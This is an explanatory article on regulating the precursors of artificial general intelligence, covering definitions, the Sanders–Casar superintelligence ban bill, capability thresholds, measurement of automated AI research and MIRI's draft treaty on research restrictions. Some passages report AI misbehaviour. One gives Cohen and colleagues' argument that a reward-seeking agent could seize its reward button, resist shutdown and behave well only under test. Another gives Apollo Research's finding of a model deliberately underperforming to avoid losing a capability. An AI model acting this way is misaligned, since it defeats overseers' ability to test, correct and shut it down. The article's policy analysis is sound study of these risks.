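# Regulating the Precursors of Artificial General Intelligence

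## What it means to regulate a precursor

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or "general AI") is AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks. A precursor of general AI is an input, method, capability or system that makes general AI easier to build. Regulating a precursor means making law about it, for instance about computer chips, in order to prevent general AI, delay it, or influence what sort people build. Governments already regulate indirectly in this way when they restrict the sale of ordinary chemicals that people can turn into explosives.

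A law regulating the precursors of AGI should restrict useful, limited AI as little as possible. Its drafters therefore need a way to distinguish limited systems from general ones, which is hard to do.

### Narrow and general systems

Narrow AI is AI for one task or a small family of tasks, such as translating text or predicting the shapes of proteins. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical test: after a small change in context or task, people usually have to reprogram a narrow system before it works well again. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper and that Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001.

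The influential position paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts these systems by how well they perform compared with people who have the relevant skill, and by how wide a range of tasks they perform at that standard. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). The chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, while ChatGPT in 2023 was general but only emerging. Superintelligence would be both superhuman and general.

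That scheme has just two columns for breadth, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and grade it from 0 (no ability in any domain) to 5 (the entire range of human cognitive tasks).

A chess program would get a 1 on their scale because it masters one task but can't apply that skill even to closely related ones. They also give a 1 to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. But DeepMind's later AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm, which already fits their description of a 2.

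A coding agent is harder to place. It is a program that writes, runs and corrects software on a person's instructions. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how such tools went from completing lines of code to working with minimal human oversight. Writing software is a single trade, which suggests a low grade for generality, but an agent that can write almost any program can also analyse a survey or run a physics simulation. It also usually runs on the same kind of language model as a general assistant. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools or added memory can change what kind of agent a system is without changing the underlying model. A statute that exempted narrow AI would have to specify whether "narrow" refers to the product's advertised purpose, the model inside it, or what customers use it for.

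A general assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions about law, cooking and physics in one conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave an early version a 3, for success in several domains that call on different mental abilities. Such breadth can be very uneven, though. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models in ten areas worth ten points each. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. Models have improved since then, but the legal difficulty does not depend on the scores. Under a definition that requires breadth, a system could outdo nearly every mathematician and still not count as general AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points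 out that the definition also leaves open whether good performance on request is enough or whether the system must also act on its own, which a drafter would have to settle.

### Why act before general AI exists

The simplest law about general AI would apply only after someone had built a system that met the definition. The builder would then have to register it, for example, or submit it to inspection.

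Yampolskiy and Fox (2013), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, give the main reason to doubt this plan. A human-level system running on ordinary computers could add hardware and continue its engineers' software work, so it would probably not stay at human level for long. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, a machine that surpassed every human mind could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, is now called recursive self-improvement. Legal penalties work through fear of punishment, but Yampolskiy and Fox argue that an AI far more powerful than people could evade monitoring and resist punishment. A rule that took effect only when human-level AI arrived might therefore be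 enforceable only briefly.

The argument assumes a fast transition from human-level AI to something much stronger, which nobody has observed. If the transition took years, legislators could examine the first human-level system before writing their rules. But a rule that applies only once general AI arrives could fail even without an intelligence explosion. In the scheme of Morris and colleagues, a system may perform a few tasks far better than the rest, and AI research could be one of those tasks. Such a system would speed up work towards general AI before the rule applied to it.

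Politics also delays regulation. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested in 2012 that governments might act only after a "Sputnik moment", an achievement that made general AI seem possible to the public. According to a summary of their argument in *Regulation and AI Risk*, an overview on the online forum LessWrong, human-level AI might then arrive before diplomats could finish negotiating a treaty.

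A rule triggered by a catastrophe comes too late to prevent that catastrophe. Curl and Rozenshtein compare rules that prevent harm with rules that respond to it. Responding lets society learn from what went wrong and adjust, but it works badly when harm is fast or irreversible. Liability for damages is partly preventive, since a company that expects to pay has a reason to take care, but it depends on a working court and a solvent defendant still existing afterwards. Prevention has drawbacks too, in their account, because lawmakers have to predict the harm and may well restrict too much when a technology has so many uses.

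### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave this problem its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, society must foresee them while it can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that it seldom can. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells the book's example of the car. In 1908 the car's design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but change is slow and expensive because other technologies have come to depend on the car.

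A lawmaker who regulates the precursors of general AI chooses to act early, and so accepts not knowing what general AI would do or which of today's chips, techniques and products will help bring it about.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little cost. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict the harms at all cannot decide how much to spend on it. Croy thinks most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, so partial prediction is possible. If Yampolskiy and Fox are right, the remedy has another weakness for general AI, because a mistake there might leave nobody able to correct it. The remedy makes more sense as advice about the law itself, since a restriction that expires after two years is easier to correct than a permanent ban.

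The dilemma is also weaker in practice than in theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests it against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that regulators did well when they already understood how a technology caused harm, even if the technology was new. They also did well with airliners and nuclear reactors, whose risks nobody could calculate fully. In those cases, a limited number of competent organisations ran the facilities, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Regulators have had more trouble with what the article calls weakly defined technologies, such as artificial intelligence, which are loose collections of methods and aims that the public knows by one name. A rule that targets the name tends to cover too much or too little, and researchers can often get around it, as they did with early laws against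 cloning.

Some precursors of general AI are harder to regulate than others. An advanced chip is more like a nuclear reactor, because it can be counted and only a few manufacturers make it. A body of research on one approach to AI is much closer to cloning.

### Four kinds of precursor

Inputs are the resources developers use, chiefly chips and data. Methods are ways of turning inputs into a working model, such as deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. Haney (2018), in *The Perils & Promises of Artificial General Intelligence*, reported that many AI scholars saw this method as a direct path to AGI and that legal scholars had not yet addressed how to regulate it. Capabilities are things a model can do, whatever its developers built it for, and the obvious one to watch is automating AI research. Whole narrow systems are finished products with a limited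 purpose, such as a coding agent that engineers use to build the next model.

The kinds overlap, since a single coding agent runs on chips, results from particular methods and may be able to do AI research. They are worth separating because each gives an inspector something different to look at. Customs officers can count chips, and a product has a seller, but a method may exist only as a few pages of code or an idea in a researcher's head. Finding a capability requires testing for it, and the test can miss it.

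Law can restrict any of these or facilitate a safer alternative, which gives eight combinations. The table names one possible legal tool for each.

| Precursor | Restricting | Facilitating |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (chips, data) | Export controls on advanced chips | Subsidised computing time for safety research |
| Methods (training algorithms) | Approval by a review board before a project starts | Public grants for methods that make models easier to check |
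| Capabilities (such as automating AI research) | A ban on releasing models that pass a set test of the capability | Prizes for protective capabilities, such as repairing security flaws |
| Whole narrow systems (such as coding agents) | A licence before sale | Government purchase of narrow tools, for instance in medicine |

Curl and Rozenshtein observe that rules become blunter the further they are from the final use. A rule on chips affects everyone who needs them, whatever they plan to do with them. A rule on one product can be much more precise, but someone then has to monitor how people use it. Computing power still attracts attention because, according to Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, enormous computations are the only known way to make powerful general AI.

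Mistakes in the facilitating column are safer than mistakes in the other column only if the funded work does not contribute to general AI. In that case, a misdirected grant wastes only money. But a subsidy for a supposedly safe method could also speed up the development of general AI.

### Where the question came from

The earliest proposals concerned research. Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) lists calls for AI review boards going back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003 and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed boards like those that vet medical research. Experts would judge whether a project stayed within a limited domain or might lead to general AI, so the scheme depended on their ability to tell the difference.

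Others thought restriction would backfire. In LessWrong's summary of the debate, McGinnis argued in 2010 that rules would have to be global to work, that people could do AGI research in a garage, and that governments should fund safe projects and leave the rest unregulated. Kaushal and Nolan added in 2015 that restrictions give a head start to whoever ignores them. Scherer replied the same year that large companies and governments were coming to dominate AI, which made it easier to regulate than McGinnis had suggested. For the most powerful systems, Scherer's point has held up better than McGinnis's because the computing they require is expensive.

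In the book chapter *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, Mahler (2022) examined whether the EU's policymaking on AI was relevant to AGI. Mahler noted that the AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in 2021, directly regulated only specific types of narrow AI. Mahler took seriously the concern that AGI might improve itself into superintelligence, but called the dystopian versions of it highly controversial and uncertain, and concluded that existing narrow AI should be the priority. If general AI develops from narrow systems, however, every rule on those systems also regulates a precursor to some degree, even if its drafters did not intend it to.

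EU law has since moved closer to regulating the precursors of AGI. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) interpret the final Act's provisions on general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, as a shift from reacting to technology to anticipating it, though they question how enforceable and future-proof the Act will be. In *Regulation of Artificial General Intelligence*, Astromskis (2027) goes well beyond Mahler and builds a complete legal framework that treats runaway AI progress as a legitimate subject of scientific study.

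### The choice problem

A regulator of precursors has to choose targets before knowing which ones matter, and experts dispute whether anyone can predict this. A wrong choice either deprives society of a useful technology that would never have led to general AI or leaves the real route open. Restricting more targets makes the second error less likely but the first more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten lines of research, that two of them would each be enough to produce general AI, and that a regulator who cannot tell them apart restricts five at random. On average, four of the five restrictions fall on harmless work, and the chance of blocking both routes is about 22%. Restricting nine of the ten raises that chance to 80%, but it also restricts at least seven of the eight harmless lines. Even a modest ability to tell the lines apart would improve these odds.

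## Banning the capabilities that would come before superintelligence

A regulator who cannot tell which line of research leads to general AI could instead regulate systems by what they can do. Such a law lists abilities that a dangerous system would need, such as carrying out AI research without people, and restricts any system that has them, whatever method produced it. One ambitious attempt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026.

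### Why target capabilities

AI methods can go out of date faster than laws do. In 2018, Haney reported that many AI scholars saw deep reinforcement learning as a direct path to AGI. If a legislature had restricted that method then, the law would not have covered GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released two years later that learned by predicting the next word of a text. A rule about systems that can break into computers would apply to either kind of model once it could do so.

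A system's capabilities are also a better guide to its danger than its training method. The same reinforcement learning algorithm can train a robot arm or a program that plays video games, but a system that can break into a hospital's computers is a threat however its developers trained it. A rule based on capabilities should also leave most narrow AI alone. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins cannot copy itself to another machine or design a better AI model, so a law about those abilities would have little effect on its makers.

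In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett based the argument on what courts need. A legal definition determines which systems a law covers, so judges must be able to apply it to particular systems. Schuett wanted definitions that are precise, understandable and practical to check, that stay useful as technology changes, and that cover neither much more nor much less than the law's purpose requires. Schuett thought no definition of "artificial intelligence" met these criteria, and therefore recommended that legislators avoid the term, start from the risk they want to reduce, and define the technical approach, application or capability that gives rise to it. For a law about general AI, this means defining the capabilities that could lead to it. A judge would then have to decide only whether a system could do a specified thing, rather than whether it was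 generally intelligent.

### Why a ban needs thresholds

Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (Hernández, 2025) objects that a ban defined by this outcome cannot work as law, because it would apply only after the catastrophe, when nobody would be left to enforce it. A court could arguably assess beforehand whether a system "could lead to" extinction, but the natural evidence would be what the system can do. Hernández recommends writing those abilities into the law.

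Other fields of law already penalise risky conditions before any harm occurs. Hernández notes that under the EU's data protection law, a company can be fined for poor security even if no intruder has exploited it. A manufacturer in Europe is liable for a defective product even after taking every possible care. Under this rule, called strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove intent or carelessness. Hernández wants it to apply to systems that cross a capability threshold.

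Hernández argues that AI law needs sharper concepts than the vague ones courts routinely handle, because society can absorb a wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, while a single mistake about an extinction-level system could be final. Murder also carries a prison sentence, which discourages people from testing the boundary. Hernández expects an AGI ban to look more like the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, which apply to selling or using certain systems, such as those for social scoring, and rely mainly on fines. Companies would then treat the boundary as multinationals treat tax law, staying formally legal while defeating much of the law's purpose. AI researchers call this "Goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

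Hernández offers autonomous replication, large-scale resource acquisition and systematic deception as examples of capabilities a ban could name, but these are still far from being thresholds. Nuclear agreements, which Hernández takes as the template, specify kilograms of plutonium, and deception has no such unit. A drafter could write a much more exact rule, for instance that a model must not copy itself to a second computer and resume running there in five or more of ten trials. That rule would be easy to enforce but also easy to evade, because a developer could train the model to fail at that particular task while leaving the underlying skill intact.

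Hernández's two demands conflict, because the more exactly a law describes its test, the better a company can prepare for it. One solution is to define the capability in words and let a regulator keep the test questions secret and change them often, as examination boards do. This would make the law less predictable, which is a serious drawback if the penalty is prison, since people who face a criminal charge have a strong claim to know in advance what the law forbade.

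### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their plan on 3 September 2026, when Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described the legislation as "forthcoming". They introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. In those three weeks they changed the definition of what they wanted to ban. The table compares their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with their statement on the day of introduction, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces.

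| Element | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems not yet at that level | Included if someone could easily modify them to reach it | No mention |
| Power to do harm | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

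The first wording would have banned general AI along with superintelligence, since it covered systems that only match human performance. It might also have covered products already on sale. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. A prosecutor could have argued that a leading assistant like Astra, perhaps with a few added tools, matched human performance over a broad enough range. The second wording sets a higher bar and so threatens fewer existing products, but it removes human-level AI from the permanent ban. Under either wording, the ban's scope depends heavily on whose performance counts as human. In Morris and colleagues' scheme, a system that outperforms the median skilled adult is still far below one that outperforms everyone.

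The second half of the definition concerns the power to do harm. It avoids Hernández's objection in principle, because a system can have the ability to overthrow a government without having used it. But nobody can safely test for that ability, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities, which the bill lists.

#### The precursor characteristics

Casar highlighted a ban on AI that displays "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In the sponsors' statement, Casar said the bill would also immediately halt AI's ability "to develop new AI instead of humans". He told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement,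 according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

Accounts differ on how strict this part of the bill is. Roll Call describes a ban, but *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign for the new regulator to watch for. A company whose model showed a warning sign would face closer inspection, whereas a ban would require it to remove the ability or give up the model.

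The listed abilities also differ in whether they bring general AI closer. Developing new AI is a precursor in the full sense, because a system that can do it makes general AI easier to build. A system's ability to change its own functions may also be a precursor, if the changes are improvements. Helping someone design a chemical weapon is dangerous but brings general AI no closer. Legislators may still have good reason to ban this ability, since removing it from a model would protect the public from chemical weapons, but doing so would not prevent the development of superintelligence.

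#### The pause and the new department

The bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which, according to Stan, means systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk at the same threshold. This threshold measures the amount of computation and doesn't directly measure ability. Hernández had predicted that policymakers would use this proxy if nobody gave them better definitions.

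The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It would have no fixed length, so a government that was slow to hire, or that disliked the department, could prolong it by not finishing this work. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

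The department would monitor leading systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of abilities such as ignoring shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

#### Penalties

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. Sanders and Casar call these corporate penalties the "corporate death penalty".

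These penalties address Hernández's worry that companies would treat fines as a business expense, but they do not amount to strict liability. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate the law "recklessly". In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly disregarding a serious risk. An executive whose staff had run respectable tests and found nothing would have a good defence, even if the model was later found to have a banned ability. The deterrent effect of the prison terms therefore depends on how well the tests detect banned abilities.

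#### Reactions and prospects

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, opposed gambling on a technology that could turn out either very well or disastrously. An engineer at Google DeepMind, Swante Scholz, said in a personal capacity that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

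The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares much of this concern, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month, he had argued for an enforceable, verifiable agreement between President Trump and China's President Xi.

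Some in the technology industry also opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments, with each company choosing its own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a reasonable answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address the worry that Chinese developers would continue while American ones waited. In response to the broader charge of exaggeration, Sanders said it was better to be called an alarmist than to be a grandfather "asleep at the wheel". Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs.

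The bill is still in committee. When it was introduced, Republicans controlled Congress and the bill was unlikely to pass. Common Dreams reported that Sanders and Casar wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won both houses in November, which they did. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January 2027. They would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence".

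### Prohibiting long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed a narrower ban in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in 2024. They focused on long-term planning agents, which choose between plans by estimating which will better serve a given goal over a long period. The main examples are agents trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible.

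Their argument starts from such an agent's incentives. Imagine that a person rewards an agent by pressing a button whenever it has done good work. A weak agent gets the most reward by working well, but a much stronger one could get more by taking control of the button and preventing anyone from taking it back or switching the agent off. It would have reason to do this even without any hostility towards people, because interference would reduce its expected reward.

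Testing would not reveal the problem safely. An agent that plans far ahead can recognise that behaving well during a test will bring it more freedom afterwards, so good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe. A test realistic enough to give the agent a true opportunity to seize control would itself be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this type, rather than let them build the agents first and prove them safe later.

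Enforcing such a ban requires a way to judge capability before the agent exists. The proposal is to track the resources that could produce one, including large trained models that a developer might start from, and to require developers to report what they hold and how they use it. Regulators could then estimate a project's potential capabilities from the resources that went into it. This addresses deceptive test results more directly than the Sanders bill does, but it is less precise, because the same resources can produce harmless systems.

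The definition also has a weakness, because whether an agent plans over a long period is a matter of degree. A developer could train an agent on hour-long tasks and then have it carry out hundreds in sequence, so it might pursue a goal for months without having been trained to do so. A statute would have to specify whether "long-term" describes the training or the behaviour. Developers can avoid a rule about training by using short tasks, while a rule about behaviour would again require regulators to observe the finished agent.

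### Automated AI research

People in this debate now name AI research more often than any other capability, because it would drive recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for an option to slow or pause AI development. Governments and companies would need to agree on what to watch for in order to use such an option at the right time.

Companies have started to publish figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers hand to AI agents. In October 2026, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

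Completing more tasks does not necessarily speed up research as a whole. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one new model's unusually strong result to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

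The two statements can both be true. Progress in AI may need ever more effort to continue at the same rate, so help from AI could be essential to recent gains even if the overall pace stayed constant. The work may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The difficulty for a legislator is that one company went from reporting no significant speed-up to calling AI's help a major factor within about two months, and outsiders had little means of checking either claim.

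*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a more controlled test of research judgement, the skill of choosing which experiment to run next. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. The study compared each model with 24 expert researchers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

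### Which measurement could trigger a law

A legal trigger has to produce the same result no matter who applies it, and the company concerned must not be able to change that result at will. OpenAI's completion rate meets neither requirement. Its staff decide which tasks to give to agents, and people assign harder tasks as the agents improve, so the rate could stay flat while ability rose. A company approaching a legal limit of, say, 50% could stay below it by giving agents more of the work they do badly. A regulator could correct for this by fixing a set of tasks in advance, but that would be a new test instead of a record of ordinary work.

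Google DeepMind's figure comes closest to measuring whether AI is accelerating AI development, which is what the law is ultimately about. But it has two serious defects as a trigger. It shows acceleration only after it has lasted long enough to stand out from the trend, and it cannot easily separate the effect of AI assistance from that of a larger budget. The share of code changes that need human help is simpler to count. But a company could lower that share without any new capability by letting engineers approve changes less carefully, or keep it high by requiring a person to play a small part in each change.

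TasteVal is the best candidate of the three. Its tasks are the same for every model and it has a human baseline, so an independent examiner could use it to test models from different companies. But it covers only one part of research, and it has only eight tasks, so a developer could prepare a model for them if they were written into law. A legal trigger would need a large stock of unpublished tasks, with new ones added regularly.

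The law would also need a numerical threshold, which is hard to choose because models are improving so quickly. Opus 5.5 has already passed parity with the best expert without setting off an obvious intelligence explosion, which weakens the case for setting the threshold there. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, models would go from 2.3 times the best human attempt to ten times in about six and a half months. Efficiency would increase sixteenfold if the legislature took a year to pass the law. The legislature might do better to let a regulator set the threshold and revise it.

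The consequences of crossing the threshold also matter. If crossing it triggers a ban, a false alarm takes away a company's product, and both sides will dispute the measurement. A false alarm does far less harm if the company only has to admit inspectors or report how much research AI is doing. The measurements available in 2026 are good enough to justify duties like these, but none is reliable enough to justify a prison sentence.

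### Finding the capability in time

A capability ban could fail by covering too much from the start. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' statement gives this objection some support, because it says people have learned in recent months that models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and "automate research to build smarter AI". Sanders and Casar present these abilities as the reason to act, so they may not mind if their rule covers some current models. But a ban on existing AI is a different policy from a ban on the precursors of superintelligence, and it would meet much more resistance.

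The other listed traits show the same problem, even in narrow systems. Libratus, a program that beat leading poker professionals in 2017, deceived humans by bluffing. A coding agent that edits its own configuration file modifies its own functions in some sense. A chatbot that explains a textbook reaction gives a little help to someone trying to design chemical weapons. The definition of each trait needs a threshold and a baseline to separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones. For weapons, the baseline could be what the same person could achieve with a search engine and a library. For deception, the rule might cover only systems that mislead their own operators about what they are doing, which would exclude Libratus.

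Capability tests may understate what a model can do. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test together with documents describing what would happen afterwards. When the documents said high scores would be rewarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly. When they said that a score above 50% would lead developers to remove the model's arithmetic ability, it answered 34% correctly. The experiment resembles a small capability ban, with a threshold and a penalty for exceeding it. The models tested were much weaker than those of 2026. They had also read about the threshold shortly before the test, but a future model could learn a ban's threshold from the published statute.

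Examiners can make such underperformance harder. They can give a model extra training on the task to bring out a hidden skill, inspect its internal workings, or compare its test scores with its performance in daily use. These methods require far more access than an ordinary customer has. A capability law would therefore have to both list forbidden abilities and give regulators access to the models inside companies.

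That access also matters because examiners can test for an ability only in a system that already has it, so the rule never prevents the first such system from being built. For many dangers this is tolerable. If examiners find before release that a model can help design a pathogen, its developer can remove the skill or delete the model before the public gets access. Approval before release does much less about automated research, since a company can use a research system internally and never sell it. The bill's requirement for plans before development would help here if someone could predict from a plan what the model would be able to do.

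Regulators could also test models at regular intervals during training and set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. How far below depends on how quickly models improve between tests. At TasteVal's rate of doubling every three months, a company's best system could become four times as efficient between inspections six months apart. If the danger began at eight times the efficiency of the best human researcher, the limit would have to be twice the researcher's efficiency, which Claude Opus 5.5 had already passed by October 2026.

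## Restricting AI research

Restrictions on research apply to the search for better methods, at an earlier stage than capability tests. They are the most controversial way to regulate precursors because they can make it illegal to run an experiment, teach a technique or publish a paper.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Article VIII restricts research. Scher and colleagues concede that this is "normally a bad idea" but think that a halt would fail without it.

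### Why limits on hardware would weaken

The draft bans training a model with more than 10^24 operations and requires approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that these limits are not enough because better algorithms and hardware keep making a dangerous system easier to train.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that much work in a week, and the draft lets people own that many without monitoring. Inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, eventually including home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it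 would be wrong to try.

Steady progress gives regulators some warning, but a sudden advance may not. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An approach other than deep learning might need so little computing power that limits on chips would hardly affect it.

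One reply is that limits on chips also slow research, because experiments need chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and that no known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. But Scher also notes that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and that the benefit of some of the most important innovations depends on scale. Under a cap on computing power, researchers could therefore still produce new ideas, but would find it harder to tell which ones work.

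### What Article VIII restricts

The article restricts research only if it would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four categories:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs
- methods for spreading training across many sites so that it escapes monitored facilities, or for getting around the limits on computation
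- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The restrictions extend beyond machine learning, because a treaty that covered only today's methods would encourage researchers to look for others. For example, work on brain-inspired AI could become restricted if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

An earlier version appeared as *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It covered much more, restricting any improvement to the methods behind leading models that made them more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The newer text is far more tolerable to ordinary researchers because it includes the words "significantly" and "dramatically".

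The new text's narrower terms also leave a gap for small improvements that add up. Twelve improvements that each made training 10% more efficient would together make it about three times as efficient. That equals the yearly progress that worries Scher and colleagues, though none of the twelve is dramatic. Their commentary says the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, which is closer to the old text than to the new one. Negotiators would have to choose between a narrow rule that lets steady progress continue and a broad one that covers much of machine learning.

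#### Controlled and prohibited work

A technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the treaty from day to day. Its Research Controls division would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and open it to the division's review. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list of banned assistance is long to stop people from evading the ban by dividing a project between countries, for instance by employing a programmer in one country to operate chips in another.

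The draft leaves the division, in which every member country would have a representative, to decide what makes an activity prohibited rather than controlled. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundary and could move it as the field changed. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would sit above the division, and either country could veto the agency's decisions. In an emergency, the agency's director-general could change the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

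This flexibility suits a fast-moving subject, but it makes research hard to plan. A doctoral student might lawfully start a four-year project and find a year later that it had been prohibited.

#### The exemption for applications

Article VIII permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work does not "advance general cognitive capabilities". A hospital could develop a better system for reading scans, but not a better way of training general-purpose models.

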